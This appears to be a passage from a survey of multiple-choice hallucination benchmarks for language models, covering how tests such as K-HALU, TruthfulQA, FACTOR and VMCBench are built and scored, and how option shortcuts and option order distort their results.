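An ordinary multiple-choice item is faulty if two of its options are right, but *K-HALU* (Seo and Lim, 2025) deliberately includes questions with more than one right option. Each of its 2,170 questions has a Korean document, the document's publication date and five statements. Half of the questions ask which statements are faithful to the document, and half ask which are hallucinated. One option is right in 60% of the questions, two in 30% and three in 10%. A model gets the point only if it selects all the right options and no others.

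The documents came from a public collection that already included true statements people had written about each text. GPT-4o turned these into five faithful and five hallucinated statements per document, rewording the faithful ones so that a model couldn't recognise them from its training data. Seo and Lim then chose statements of similar length, so that length would not reveal the answer. Some distractors are still weak. For example, a question about Google's Android One phone includes a statement about an "iPhone One", which a reader can reject without seeing the document.

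Three OpenAI models checked the statements and flagged 158 questions. Human annotators reviewed these and found that only 21 needed changes. They didn't review the other 2,012 questions, so any mistake that all three checkers missed is still in the test. That seems a real risk because the checkers are closely related to the model that wrote the statements.

The results depend heavily on the wording of the question. Five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 37% to 55% when asked to pick faithful statements, but only 11% to 14% when asked to pick hallucinated ones. For these models, Seo and Lim counted the most probable statements as the choices, selecting as many as there were right answers. Guessing would then score about 16%. The scores below chance suggest that the models gave faithful statements a higher probability whatever the instruction, which lowered their scores on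 half of the test. Seo and Lim conclude instead that open models are poor at detecting hallucinations. GPT-4o, which named its choices directly, scored 81% and 76% on the two kinds of question, though it had also written the statements.

### TruthfulQA and its multiple-choice versions

A set of open questions with reference answers already contains most of what a converted test needs. The best-known example is *TruthfulQA* (2021), for which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans wrote 817 short questions in 38 categories. They were looking for "imitative falsehoods", false statements so common in training text that a model learns to repeat them. They tested questions on a model and removed those it consistently got right, then used what they had learned to write 380 more.

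In the original free-form test, a model writes an answer of one or two sentences, and people or a specially trained judge model grade it. Each question has a list of true answers, taken from Wikipedia or another source, and a list of false ones, partly from internet searches for misconceptions about the topic. The lists include different wordings of the same answer because they were meant to help with grading.

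The multiple-choice versions reuse these lists. *No One Size Fits All* (2026), a work on reducing hallucinations, describes the two standard ones. In MC1, each question has one true answer and several false ones, and the answer with the highest probability counts as the model's choice. MC2 allows several true answers and measures how much of the total probability they receive. If $T$ is the set of true answers to a question $Q$ and $F$ the set of false ones, the score is

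$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{a \in T} p(a \mid Q)}{\sum_{a \in T \cup F} p(a \mid Q)}$$

Suppose the question is what happens to chewing gum after someone swallows it, and a model gives the answers these probabilities:

| Answer | True? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It passes through the digestive system | yes | 0.03 |
| It leaves the body within days | yes | 0.01 |
| It stays in the stomach for seven years | no | 0.04 |
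| It stays in the stomach for years | no | 0.02 |

The MC2 score is 0.04 / 0.10, or 40%. In an MC1 item with the first true answer and both false ones, the model scores zero, because its most probable answer is the myth about seven years. MC2 gives partial credit where MC1 gives none, but the model never really chooses an answer. An MC2 score also depends on the lists of true and false answers. A model that gave every answer the same probability would get 50% here, but only 20% on a question with one true answer out of five.

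In 2025, the test's creators added a version with one true and one false answer per question. They did this partly because false answers that repeat each other, like the last two in the table, can help a model find the true one. They chose each false answer by hand to express the relevant misconception, and kept it close to the true answer in length and form where they could. Random guessing scores 50% on this version.

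The older formats are still used. *No One Size Fits All* relies mainly on MC1 because it makes methods easy to compare. But all the versions share the original choice of questions. They can test whether a model repeats popular myths, but they are little help in predicting how it would do on ordinary facts in, say, medicine or law.

### Converting questions automatically

Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote their false answers by hand, whereas AutoConverter, which Zhang and colleagues built for questions about images, uses GPT-4o to write them. Zhang and colleagues were also motivated by how hard free-form answers are to grade. On one set of image questions, GPT-4o scored 32% with automatic word matching and 88% after people corrected the grading. A GPT-4o judge did much better than word matching, but on another set of questions, replacing the judge's May 2024 version with the August version raised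 the scores by 6%, although the models' ranking stayed the same.

The converter keeps the original question and answer and adds three distractors. GPT-4o proposes candidates for each of five kinds of error: misunderstanding a concept, misreading the image, faulty reasoning, mishandling data, and being misled by the question itself. It gives a reason for each candidate. Another copy of GPT-4o then reviews the candidates for plausibility, the first copy revises them, and a third copy selects the hardest. Questions that score below 4 out of 5 on the final check for a single right answer go back for rewriting.

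One question shows a triangle in a circle and asks for the radius. Two sides of the triangle are 8 and 15 inches, and the third is the diameter, which is 17 inches, so the radius is 8.5. The converter's distractors are 23 (adding the two sides), 17 (giving the diameter instead of the radius) and 9.5 (halving 17 incorrectly). When Zhang and colleagues just asked GPT-4o for three wrong answers, it gave 7.5, 12 and 10, which are less closely tied to a likely mistake.

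A question about a painting shows how this can go wrong. The right answer is that the painting focuses on Manifest Destiny, and the distractors include the sublime in nature and natural beauty and wilderness. If the painting shows a grand landscape, these distractors are also reasonable answers. GPT-4o's note on the sublime describes it as "visually correct".

Difficulty can therefore be a misleading sign of quality. Without the rewriting step, the average score of four models on a set of exam questions fell from 40.7% to 37.8%. GPT-4o's average rating of the questions for having a single right answer also fell, from 4.69 to 4.28, so at least some of the extra difficulty probably came from faulty questions.

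Zhang and colleagues applied the converter to 9,450 questions from 20 existing sets. Their annotators reviewed all the questions rated below 5 and 1,101 of those rated 5, and removed the faulty ones. The remaining 9,018 questions make up a test called VMCBench. About 7,050 of them were rated 5 and had no human review. If their error rate matches the 5% found in the reviewed ones, roughly 350 are faulty, or 4% of the test. In the review, 59% of the errors were wrong answers in the original data, which better distractors can't fix.

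VMCBench covers image questions in general, so a low score can come from poor geometry skills as easily as from hallucinating things that aren't in the image. Using it to test hallucination would require choosing suitable questions and probably keeping only the distractors based on misreading the image.

### What the builder controls

The table compares the six tests by what a builder can control.

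| Test | Which facts it covers | Where the wrong options come from | How the builders checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTOR | Sentences from any factual text | Small edits by InstructGPT | Automatic filters, with a hand check of 954 options |
| Factual Inconsistency Benchmark | Claims in news summaries | Real mistakes by 22 models | People checked all summaries |
| UHGEval | News details that models got wrong | Real mistakes by five models | GPT-4, then people |
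| K-HALU | Statements about Korean documents | GPT-4o rewrites of true statements | Three models, with human review of 158 questions |
| TruthfulQA | Popular misconceptions | Hand-written false answers | References with sources |
| VMCBench | Whatever the original questions cover | GPT-4o, by type of error | GPT-4o ratings, with human review of 2,400 questions |

FACTOR gives the most control over which facts are tested. A hospital, for example, could apply it to its own treatment guidelines and test a model on exactly those. Natural mistakes can't be produced on demand for chosen facts, because they exist only where a model has already gone wrong. An existing question set covers a fixed selection of facts, which may suit a different purpose.

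Natural mistakes are better evidence of what models get wrong, but they also reflect the tendencies of the models that made them, such as copying whole sentences. They are harder to label too, because a free continuation can contain a claim that nobody can confirm or refute, while an edited sentence that contradicts a true one must be false. Edited sentences are therefore safer for a test with exactly one right option, even if they are less realistic.

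A builder could combine the two approaches by collecting free continuations, as Liang and colleagues did, and using an inference model like the one in FACTOR and a human check to keep only those that contradict the rest of the article. The claim about Jiangsu's green food production would probably be removed, and the invented basketball coach would stay only if the article named the real one. The test would therefore be smaller and would miss many invented details that the article doesn't mention.

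## Reading the model's choice and computing a score

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and a tester can turn those probabilities into a choice in several ways. The method can change the score a great deal. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) cites two published results for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. One is 60.2% and the other 78.6%, and the main difference is how the testers read the model's answers.

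### Three ways to read a choice

In letter scoring, the model sees every option with a letter in front of it. If $x$ is the whole prompt, ending in words like "The correct answer is:", the model's choice is the letter with the highest probability. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) writes this as

$$\hat{y} = \underset{y \in \{A, B, C, D\}}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; p(y \mid x)$$

Qiu and colleagues had the models in *LongHalQA* write the letter of their answer instead. This also works for models available to the public only through a company's interface, which usually returns text but not the probabilities of words the tester supplies. It is the obvious method for models that reason before answering, because the letter can come at the end of the reasoning. The tester needs a program to find the letter in the reply, and a reply without a clear letter normally counts as wrong, even if the model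 interpreted the picture correctly.

In likelihood scoring, the tester puts each option separately after the prefix or question, without showing the options together, and adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens. FACTOR uses this method, which suits base models because they have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The method is also closer to how a model writes, because the model draws its own text from the same probabilities.

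In another method, separate verification, the tester shows the model one option at a time and asks whether it is right. Chandak and colleagues tried this because a model that sees only one option can't compare it with the others. Under strict scoring, the model would get the point only if it accepted the right option and rejected all the rest. A model that gets 90% of its verdicts right would get only $0.9^4$, or about 66%, of four-option items right if its mistakes were independent. A model that says yes to everything, as most models nearly did on *LongHalQA*'s long descriptions, would score zero.

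| Method | The model sees | The tester records | Runs for $k$ options | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring | All options, with letters | One letter | 1 | Models that follow instructions, with or without reasoning first |
| Likelihood scoring | One option as a continuation | The probability of its words | $k$ | Base models and small models with readable probabilities |
| Separate verification | One option and a yes/no question | A verdict on each option | $k$ | Models that follow instructions and don't lean towards yes |

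Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, argued for letters when nearly everyone used likelihoods. Letters take less computation, and likelihood scoring, they objected, confuses a probable sentence with a right answer. If a question asks which quotation comes from *Macbeth*, the true one may lose simply because its English is unusual. This objection is strong for exam questions but weaker for continuation questions, where the tester wants to know which sentence the model would tend to write. Even in a continuation question, though, an awkwardly worded true sentence can lose to a smooth false one.

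### Small models and letters

To answer by letter, a model has to work out which option is right and match it to its letter, and many small models can't do the matching. Gu and colleagues compared letter answers with option likelihoods on 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, eight of the weaker models scored close to chance with letters but above chance with likelihoods. The strongest, Llama 3 70B, scored 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% with likelihoods, so neither method is fair to both weak and strong models.

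Gu and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B-0424, during its training. When answering with letters, it scored no better than chance on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens. Its likelihood scores were above chance well before then, but letters gave the higher score afterward.

Size is only part of the explanation. StableLM2, with 1.6 billion parameters, did better on ARC-Challenge with letters, whereas the larger Falcon-7B did better with likelihoods. Robinson and colleagues found a similar effect of training on StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story and is probably their closest match to a continuation question. GPT-3 chose the right ending 76.4% of the time with its best likelihood rule and 70.8% with letters. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions, scored 82.4% with likelihoods and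 97.6% with letters.

A model can therefore get a low letter score because it has trouble with the format. This may be partly why Fuyu-8B got only 23.67% on *LongHalQA*'s continuation questions. For the questions about whether a text matches its image, Qiu and colleagues also ranked the options without showing the model all of them, and Fuyu-8B did better that way than with letters. It may still hallucinate a lot, but its letter score is poor evidence that it does.

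Gu and colleagues recommend running both methods and keeping the higher score for each model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later family of open models, follows this rule for most of the tasks used in development, but uses only letters for MMLU and its held-out multiple-choice tasks because all the models it compares score much higher with them. Keeping the higher score avoids underrating small models, but it puts results from two different tasks in one column. It would be better for a test that compares hallucination across model sizes to report both scores, so that readers don't mistake a jump caused by the switch to letters for a difference in truthfulness.

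### Sums, means and shares

Likelihood scoring needs a rule for comparing options of different lengths. Every extra token multiplies an option's probability by a number below one, so longer options tend to lose. Muhlgay and colleagues correct for this in FACTOR by taking the average per token. With $t$ as the prefix, $c$ as a continuation and $|c|$ as its length in tokens, the model's choice is the continuation with the highest value of

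$$\frac{\log p(c \mid t)}{|c|}$$

An invented example shows how much can depend on this. Suppose a true continuation has 12 tokens, 60 characters and a total log-probability of -18.0, and a false one has 10 tokens, 55 characters and a total log-probability of -16.0.

| Rule | True continuation | False continuation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | -18.0 | -16.0 | False |
| Mean per token | -1.50 | -1.60 | True |
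| Mean per character | -0.300 | -0.291 | False |

The model and its probabilities are the same in every row, but of the three rules, only FACTOR's gives the model the point.

The sum means that the model is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to write the false sentence, word for word, as the true one. But either claim can be worded in many ways, and the probability of one exact wording is a poor guide to the total for all of them. The mean removes most of the penalty for length, but it rewards predictable padding, so a false sentence that ends in a stock phrase gets a better average.

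MC2, the *TruthfulQA* score that measures the share of probability on true answers, uses the probability of each whole answer. If the two continuations above were the only answers to a question, the score would be

$$\frac{e^{-18}}{e^{-18} + e^{-16}} \approx 12\%$$

So MC2 also favours short answers. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.3, a five-token answer is about 400 times as probable as a ten-token one and almost entirely determines the share.

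A further rule divides an answer's probability by the probability the model would give it without the question. With $a$ for the answer, $q$ for the question and $u$ for a bare prompt such as "Answer:", the score is

$$\ln \frac{p(a \mid q)}{p(a \mid u)}$$

This correction helps when the right answer is a rare phrase. Gu and colleagues give the example of "Whirlpool bath", which a model is less likely to write than "Bathtub" whatever the question. Hallucination tests would have the same problem when the right answer is an obscure name and a wrong option is a famous one. The correction needs an extra run for each option.

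Robinson and colleagues found that GPT-3's score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, depended heavily on the rule. The model scored 35.0% with the sum, 46.8% with the mean per token and 57.4% with the division by the answer's own probability. On StoryCloze, all three rules gave between 75% and 77%. The rule should matter less on FACTOR than on OpenBookQA, because FACTOR's false sentences are small edits of the true one and have nearly the same length. It matters more for tests built from natural mistakes, where the options can differ in length and style. Gu and colleagues found that the mean per character gave the highest accuracy for all 15 of their models on HellaSwag, another set of continuation questions. But a tester who tries every rule and reports the highest score will overstate the model's ability, so it is safer to fix the rule before looking at the scores.

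### Correcting for guessing

A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option items right. To allow for this, suppose that a model knows the answer to a share $s$ of the items and guesses evenly among $k$ options on the rest. Its accuracy is then $s + (1 - s)/k$, and solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Correcting for guessing lowers the best continuation score in *LongHalQA*, Qwen2-VL-72B's 61.50%, to 48.7%. It lowers the worst, Fuyu-8B's 23.67%, to about -1.8%. A negative value means that the model did worse than the average guesser, and here the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

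The correction can't change the order of models within one test, since it applies the same linear formula to every score. It helps compare tests with different numbers of options. GPT-4's 60.4% on UHGEval is close to Qwen2-VL-72B's 61.50%, but UHGEval has two options per item, so GPT-4's corrected score is only 20.8%.

The formula's assumption is crude, because models can often rule out some options. A model that always rejects two wrong options and then guesses gets 50% on four-option items, which the formula converts to 33%, even though the model may not have learned the answer to any of them. The corrected figure is a rescaled accuracy and shouldn't be read as the share of facts the model has learned.

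### Order and wording

Robinson and colleagues asked GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and the most probable letter was A, for pizza. When they reversed the order, the most probable letter was still A, which now stood for French beans. To measure how much the order affects a model's answers, they gave several models 100 OpenBookQA questions with the options in all 24 possible orders, and calculated how often each model gave its own most frequent answer. A model that always picks the same answer gets 100%, even if that answer is wrong, while one that always picks the same letter gets 25%. GPT-2 and the smaller version of InstructGPT were close to 25%, so their choice of letter seems to have depended little on the options.

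Shuffling the options, as Qiu and colleagues did, stops a model that tends to pick one position from scoring higher because the right answer is often there, but it doesn't make the model's choices more meaningful. A more thorough method is to run each item several times, so that every option appears once under every letter, and add up each option's probabilities. Gu and colleagues considered this but decided it wasn't worth the computing time. Likelihood scoring avoids the problem because the options have no positions.

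Shuffling the options can change many individual answers even when it barely changes overall accuracy. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 open models, all from 2024 or earlier, on several multiple-choice hallucination tests. For Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they shuffled the options 20 times. Llama 2 13B Chat's accuracy averaged 34.8% with a standard deviation of 0.42 points, but its answer changed at least once on 60.5% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy, 34.6%, but changed its answer on only 31.0%.

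One of these models is often close to guessing, while the other tends to repeat the same wrong answer, and an accuracy score can't distinguish them. Ganesh and colleagues therefore calculate, for each question, the probability that two randomly chosen prompts get the same answer, and call the answer stable if this is at least 0.8. With 20 shuffles, a model that gives one answer 18 times and another twice just passes (0.82), while a split of 17 and 3 fails (0.745). By this standard, models gave stable, correct answers to only about 15% to 20% of the questions in *TruthfulQA* and Med-HALT, compared with typical accuracies of 25% to 30%.

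The share of questions with at least one changed answer can only grow as the tester tries more prompts, so it isn't comparable between Med-HALT, with 20 versions, and *TruthfulQA*, where Ganesh and colleagues reordered the worked examples in the prompt 50 times. For FACTOR's Wikipedia items, they had a program paraphrase the text ten times, and the six models in their main results changed their answers on 37% to 47% of the items. They didn't check that the paraphrases kept the meaning, so some of those changes may be reasonable responses to a different text.

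Yorke found much the same with a judge model, where the overall result hardly changed but many individual verdicts did. An advantage of a converted test is that the same prompt nearly always produces the same answer. But that answer may depend on the arbitrary order of the options, and repeating the run won't reveal this. Total scores are fairly stable, but claims about particular items, or about error types with only a few dozen items each, need to be tested with several option orders or wordings.

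Small changes to a sensible prompt usually have little effect on the overall score. Gu and colleagues changed the punctuation, the words before the answer and three of the five worked examples. For five models on three sets of questions, the average score over all the versions stayed within 1.4 points of the original. They warn that stranger prompts, such as those that replace letters with rare symbols, would probably cause larger shifts.

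### Telling the model to think step by step

Qiu and colleagues tried a larger change to the prompt in *LongHalQA*. They told the ten models to think step by step, listed possible types of hallucination and suggested checking the text sentence by sentence. On the continuation questions, nine of the ten scores rose, by at most 3.3 points, and Fuyu-8B's fell by 0.3 points. Qwen2-VL-72B, for example, rose from 61.50% to 64.82%. The ranking of the models did not change.

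The effect was less predictable on the other multiple-choice task, where each option is a judgment of whether a finished text matches the image, with a reason. Eight of the ten models scored lower than before, six of them by more than a point. LLaVA-1.6-34B fell furthest, from 57.40% to 45.56%, and dropped from first place to third. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models have limited ability to handle long texts, and that larger models are less affected. The claim about size doesn't fit well, since LLaVA-1.6-34B was one of the largest models.

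The experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the new prompt also listed the types of error to look for. The gain on continuation questions could come from that list. The effect of step-by-step prompting also depends on a model's training. In Gu and colleagues' trials on MMLU, it helped instruction-tuned models such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but slightly lowered the scores of base models. Scores from models that reason by default are therefore hard to compare with the 2024 results, even on the same items.

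### "None of the above" and "I don't know"

If "none of the above" is sometimes the right answer, a model can't just pick the best of the other options. It also has to check whether that option is true, which makes choosing more like verifying. However, including "none of the above" rules out likelihood scoring. Gu and colleagues note that this method can't properly handle such an option, because it scores the words "none of the above" without giving the model the options they refer to.

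*Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces HumbleBench, a test built around this option. It has 22,831 questions about objects in photographs, the objects' attributes and the relations between them. Each question has five options, and option E is always "None of the above". GPT-4-Turbo wrote about 42,000 questions from existing annotations of the photographs and descriptions by another model. Human annotators then deleted 45% of the questions and corrected another 11%.

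The best of the 19 models, GLM-4.1V-Thinking, scored 73.46%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 72.20%. But a model can score well on the main test without choosing option E. In a second version, Tong and colleagues removed the right answer from every question that had one among A to D, so that E was always correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose E 28.89% of the time and GLM-4.1V-Thinking 0.06% of the time (about 14 questions). Random guessing would choose E at least 20% of the time, and 25% where the removal left four options. The second version also includes the questions for which E was already correct, so nearly all of GLM-4.1V-Thinking's correct answers on the main test must have been on questions with a right answer among A to D.

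The exception was Cambrian-8B, which chose E 60.68% of the time. It also had the lowest score on the main test, 55.56%, so it may pick E too readily. When E is always right, a high score could reflect either good judgement or a habit of choosing E. The fixed position also means that a preference for the option's meaning can't be separated from a preference for its letter. Varying the position would help control for the letter.

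Tong and colleagues also replaced all the photographs with random noise, which again makes E the only sensible choice. Qwen2.5-VL-7B now chose it 90.53% of the time, so it can use the option when there is nothing to see but struggles with real photographs and plausible wrong answers. For example, it answered that a woman photographed sitting beside some chairs was sitting on them. Phi-4 scored 67.28% on the main test but chose E for only 28.19% of the noise images, which suggests that it often answers from what photographs usually show.

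"I don't know" is a different kind of option. "None of the above" is a claim about the other options and can be right or wrong, but "I don't know" is never the answer to the question. Under plain accuracy it earns nothing, just like a mistake, so a model does better by guessing. One remedy is to subtract something for wrong answers. With $R$ right answers and $W$ wrong ones out of $N$ questions with $k$ substantive options, the score

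$$\frac{R - W/(k-1)}{N}$$

gives a pure guess an expected value of zero. If the model answers every question, this is the same as the correction for guessing. A model that has narrowed four options down to two still gains by guessing, however. If a wrong answer costs a full point, answering pays only when the model is more than 50% sure. The prompt has to state the penalty, because a model can't weigh a risk it doesn't know about.

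A hallucination test should report the number of wrong answers in its own column, because two models can get the same score with different numbers of wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 100 four-option questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong, while another gets 50 right and 10 wrong and says "I don't know" to the other 40. Both score 46.7% with the formula above, but the first gives four times as many false answers.

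## Checking that the options do not give the answer away

Even a careful scoring rule is of little use if a model can find the right option without looking at the photograph or document. A pattern in the options that makes this possible is called a choice-only shortcut. Chandak and colleagues found obvious examples in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam that has ten options per question instead of four. One biology question asks which parts of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria. The right option lists six things, while the other nine list three each. Another question asks for a change in entropy, and the right answer, 0, is the only option without a unit.

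The options in converted hallucination tests are likely to give the answer away because the right and wrong ones are usually produced differently. The right option is often a genuine or corrected sentence, while the wrong ones are edited sentences or ones made up by a model. They can therefore differ in length or style for reasons unrelated to truth.

### Hiding the question

To look for shortcuts, a tester removes the question, image or document and measures how often a model still picks the right option. Without a shortcut, the score should be close to chance. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tried this in *Artifacts or Abduction* with four open models on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag. They gave the models between 5 and 25 worked examples that also left out the question. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than it would have by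 always picking the most common answer. The highest score was 58.5%, for Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag, where chance is 25%. Of the three tests, only HellaSwag has right answers written by people and wrong ones written by a model, so the models may have recognised the difference in style.

Balepur and colleagues then tested several explanations, including that the models had memorised the answers. They kept the question but left all four options blank or made them identical, so that only a model that remembered the right letter could do well. The models rarely scored above the baseline.

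They also showed the models one option at a time, without the question, and had them label it true or false. If a model labeled $m$ options true, including the right one, it got $1/m$ of a point, and if it labeled none true, it got a quarter. On ARC-Challenge and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, so comparing the options must have helped. On HellaSwag, two models did better with one option at a time. So some cues are within a single option, and others appear only when options are compared. A model can use both kinds under letter scoring, but only the first under likelihood scoring, because there it never sees the options together.

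Without seeing the question, a model can sometimes score well by working out what it was, rather than by relying on a crude pattern. Balepur and colleagues had Llama 2 write a question to fit the options from ARC-Challenge and then answer it. In 43 of the cases they examined, the model got the right answer and its question was answerable from the options. In 42% of those, its question meant the same as the original. With photographs, a model could instead guess from what such scenes usually contain. That would be just as bad for a hallucination test, which is supposed to catch models describing the usual scene instead of the actual one.

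If the options are statements about the world, people may be able to work out the question even when it is hidden. Someone who sees only "It passes through the digestive system" and "It stays in the stomach for seven years" can guess that the question is about chewing gum and may well know the answer. A high score on such items could therefore partly reflect knowledge rather than clues in the options. This explanation doesn't apply to questions about photographs, because nobody can know how many plates are on a table without seeing it.

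### The TruthfulQA case

Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja checked whether the answer options in *TruthfulQA* give the answer away. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), reported that a simple decision tree could in theory get 79.6% on the multiple-choice version with the question hidden, compared with about 22% for random guessing.

The tree uses two rules, which also work on the chewing gum example. Suppose the options are that gum passes through the digestive system, that it stays in the stomach for seven years, and that it stays there for years. The first rule eliminates any option that implies another, because only one option can be right. If gum stayed for seven years, it would also stay for years, so "seven years" is eliminated. The second rule picks the odd one out. Two options are about gum staying in the stomach, so the remaining one is probably right. The tree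 applies both rules and guesses from the options left by whichever rule leaves fewer.

The 79.6% comes from Turner's own labelling of 256 questions, and he later noted that a logical mistake may have made it slightly too high. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules instead, the tree scored 66.6%. That is still higher than the 60% GPT-4 scored at its release, when it could see the questions.

The same work found an even simpler shortcut in HaluEval, a test in which a model judges whether a given answer is a hallucination. On the question-answering part, a rule that labels every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination is right 93.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for GPT-3.5. TurnTrout advises against using HaluEval or the original multiple-choice *TruthfulQA*.

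*TruthfulQA* responded with the version that has one true and one false answer, where neither rule works. It also reported that nearly all models scored higher on the new version than on the old one, and presented this as a sign that the extra options had not helped much. This is weak evidence, because the score expected from guessing had risen from about 22% to 50%. A better defence is that the original MC1 used likelihood scoring, so the models couldn't compare the answers. The problem arose when other people started showing models all the answers at once.

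### A classifier trained on the options

A prompted model may miss patterns that training would reveal, so Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They trained it on a test's own training questions if it had any. Otherwise, they trained it on half of the test and measured its accuracy on the other half. The last column of the table applies the correction for guessing.

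| Test | Chance | Trained classifier, options only | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

MMMU-Pro's questions are about images, and the classifier was given neither the images nor the questions. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag chosen to avoid that test's known faults, including its shortcuts.

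The scores for MMLU and MMLU-Pro are almost the same, but the MMLU-Pro score is much further above chance. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the additional wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by models make shortcuts more common. On an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model, the classifier reached 61%. The questions in these tests also differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Model-written options are still a concern for hallucination tests, because many of these tests use them as wrong answers.

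The 83% on *TruthfulQA* shows that reducing the options to two didn't solve the problem. Some of that score could come from knowledge, as in the chewing gum example. But Chandak and colleagues got a similar result by training DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model that probably knows fewer facts, so patterns in the wording seem more likely to explain it.

### A majority vote on a FACTOR item

FACTOR's method of making distractors, by changing a small part of a true sentence, could create a shortcut of its own. An item about Donne, the Queen's Representative who later became a chief justice, might have these four options, with "he became" in each:

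| Option | Opening | Office | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | After completing his term | Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu | 1987 |
| B | Before completing his term | Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu | 1985 |
| C | After completing his term | the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands | 1985 |
| D | After completing his term | Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu | 1985 |
| Most common | After completing his term | Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu | 1985 |

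Taking the most common wording in each column gives D, the true sentence. This requires no knowledge of Donne and no prefix. Each distractor has one wrong part, and the other distractors have the right version of that part, so the right version is always the most common.

Counting the differences gives the same result. If each of $n$ distractors changes a different part of the true sentence, the true sentence differs from the others in a total of $n$ places. Each distractor differs from the true sentence in one place and from each other distractor in two, for a total of $1 + 2(n-1) = 2n - 1$. With three distractors, the totals are 3 for the true sentence and 5 for each false one. With one distractor, both totals are 1 and the vote is tied.

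This is an inference from how the items are made, and Muhlgay and colleagues don't report testing it. It probably applies to many of their items, because they chose distractors with different types of error where they could and kept the edits small. The average edit distance from the true sentence was only 2.3 on the Wikipedia items. The vote can still succeed if two distractors change the same name, as long as they use different wrong names and the third keeps the right one. The right name then appears twice and each wrong name once. If all three distractors change the same part in different ways, the vote is tied.

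The shortcut didn't affect Muhlgay and colleagues' results, since likelihood scoring kept the tested models from comparing the options. But someone who reuses the items with letter scoring, perhaps because a company doesn't provide probabilities for its model, would lose this protection. Even with likelihood scoring, a model may give the true sentence a higher probability because the edited ones sound less natural. A tester could check for this by scoring the options without the prefix and seeing whether the true one still scores highest more often than chance, though factual knowledge could also explain some of those results.

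### LongHalQA without its images

Qiu and colleagues don't report testing *LongHalQA* with the images hidden, and Chandak and colleagues did not examine the benchmark. However, the way its continuation questions are built gives reason to expect a shortcut. One distractor is the original wrong sentence, the right answer is a correction of that sentence, and a second distractor is an edited version of the correction. The right answer should therefore be one change away from each of these distractors, while the two distractors should be two changes away from each other. Only the fourth option, which is newly written, doesn't fit this pattern.

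The question about the plates seems to have this problem. Three options say "such plates", and two say that the plates have different kinds of food on them. Only A, which is probably the right answer, says both. The number of plates doesn't help, because half the options say four and half say five, but the other two details are enough to single out A. The models in *LongHalQA* saw all the options together, unlike those in the FACTOR experiments, so they could compare them.

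For the other multiple-choice task, where a model judges whether a finished text matches the image, the published counts alone reveal a shortcut. Each question has one "yes" option and three "no" options, so chance is 25%, but "yes" is right for 36.7% of the image descriptions and 31.5% of the conversations. A program that read only the first word of each option and always picked "yes" would average 34.1%. Fuyu-8B scored 23.9% on this task, LLaVA-1.5-7B 35.0% and Qwen-VL-Chat 37.0%, so the last two did only slightly better than that program.

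Qiu and colleagues also report that accuracy on this task was generally much lower when the models couldn't see all the options. This may mean that comparing the options helped them, or that likelihoods are a poor way to read these models' answers.

A proper check of the continuation questions would need two runs without the image, one with only the options and one with the prefix and the options. The second run would show how much of the score doesn't depend on seeing the image. A score above chance there wouldn't necessarily be a flaw, because Qiu and colleagues also wanted to test consistency with the earlier text. With 2,139 questions, the standard error of a guesser's score is about 0.9 percentage points, so a score above about 27% would be unlikely to come from luck.

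### Do models use the shortcuts?

A model may ignore a shortcut when it can see the question. Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 J/K for the entropy question and chose the closest option, 3.2 J/K. The correct option was the only one without a unit, so the model would have got the point by picking the option that lacked one.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this more systematically. They started with 7,611 questions from six sets of commonsense questions and looked for pairs in which the right answer to each question closely matched a wrong answer to the other. They then gave both questions in a pair the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", each of which is right for one of the questions. A model that looks only at the options can't do better than 50%, because any preference it has for one option will lead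 it to the wrong answer on one of the two questions.

The search produced 820 such questions. The ranking of 12 models hardly changed on this set, whereas any models that ranked high because of shortcuts should have dropped. Kendall's tau, a form of rank correlation, was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so only about four pairs changed order in the first case and three in the second.

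This is good evidence that shortcuts did not determine the ranking, but the original scores could still be too high, since the order can stay the same if every model gains a few points from shortcuts. Such a shared gain is possible because the models with the best normal scores also tended to do best with the options alone. The experiment covered only models from early 2024 or before. The result may not apply to newer models that reason at length before answering, because they have more opportunity to compare options.

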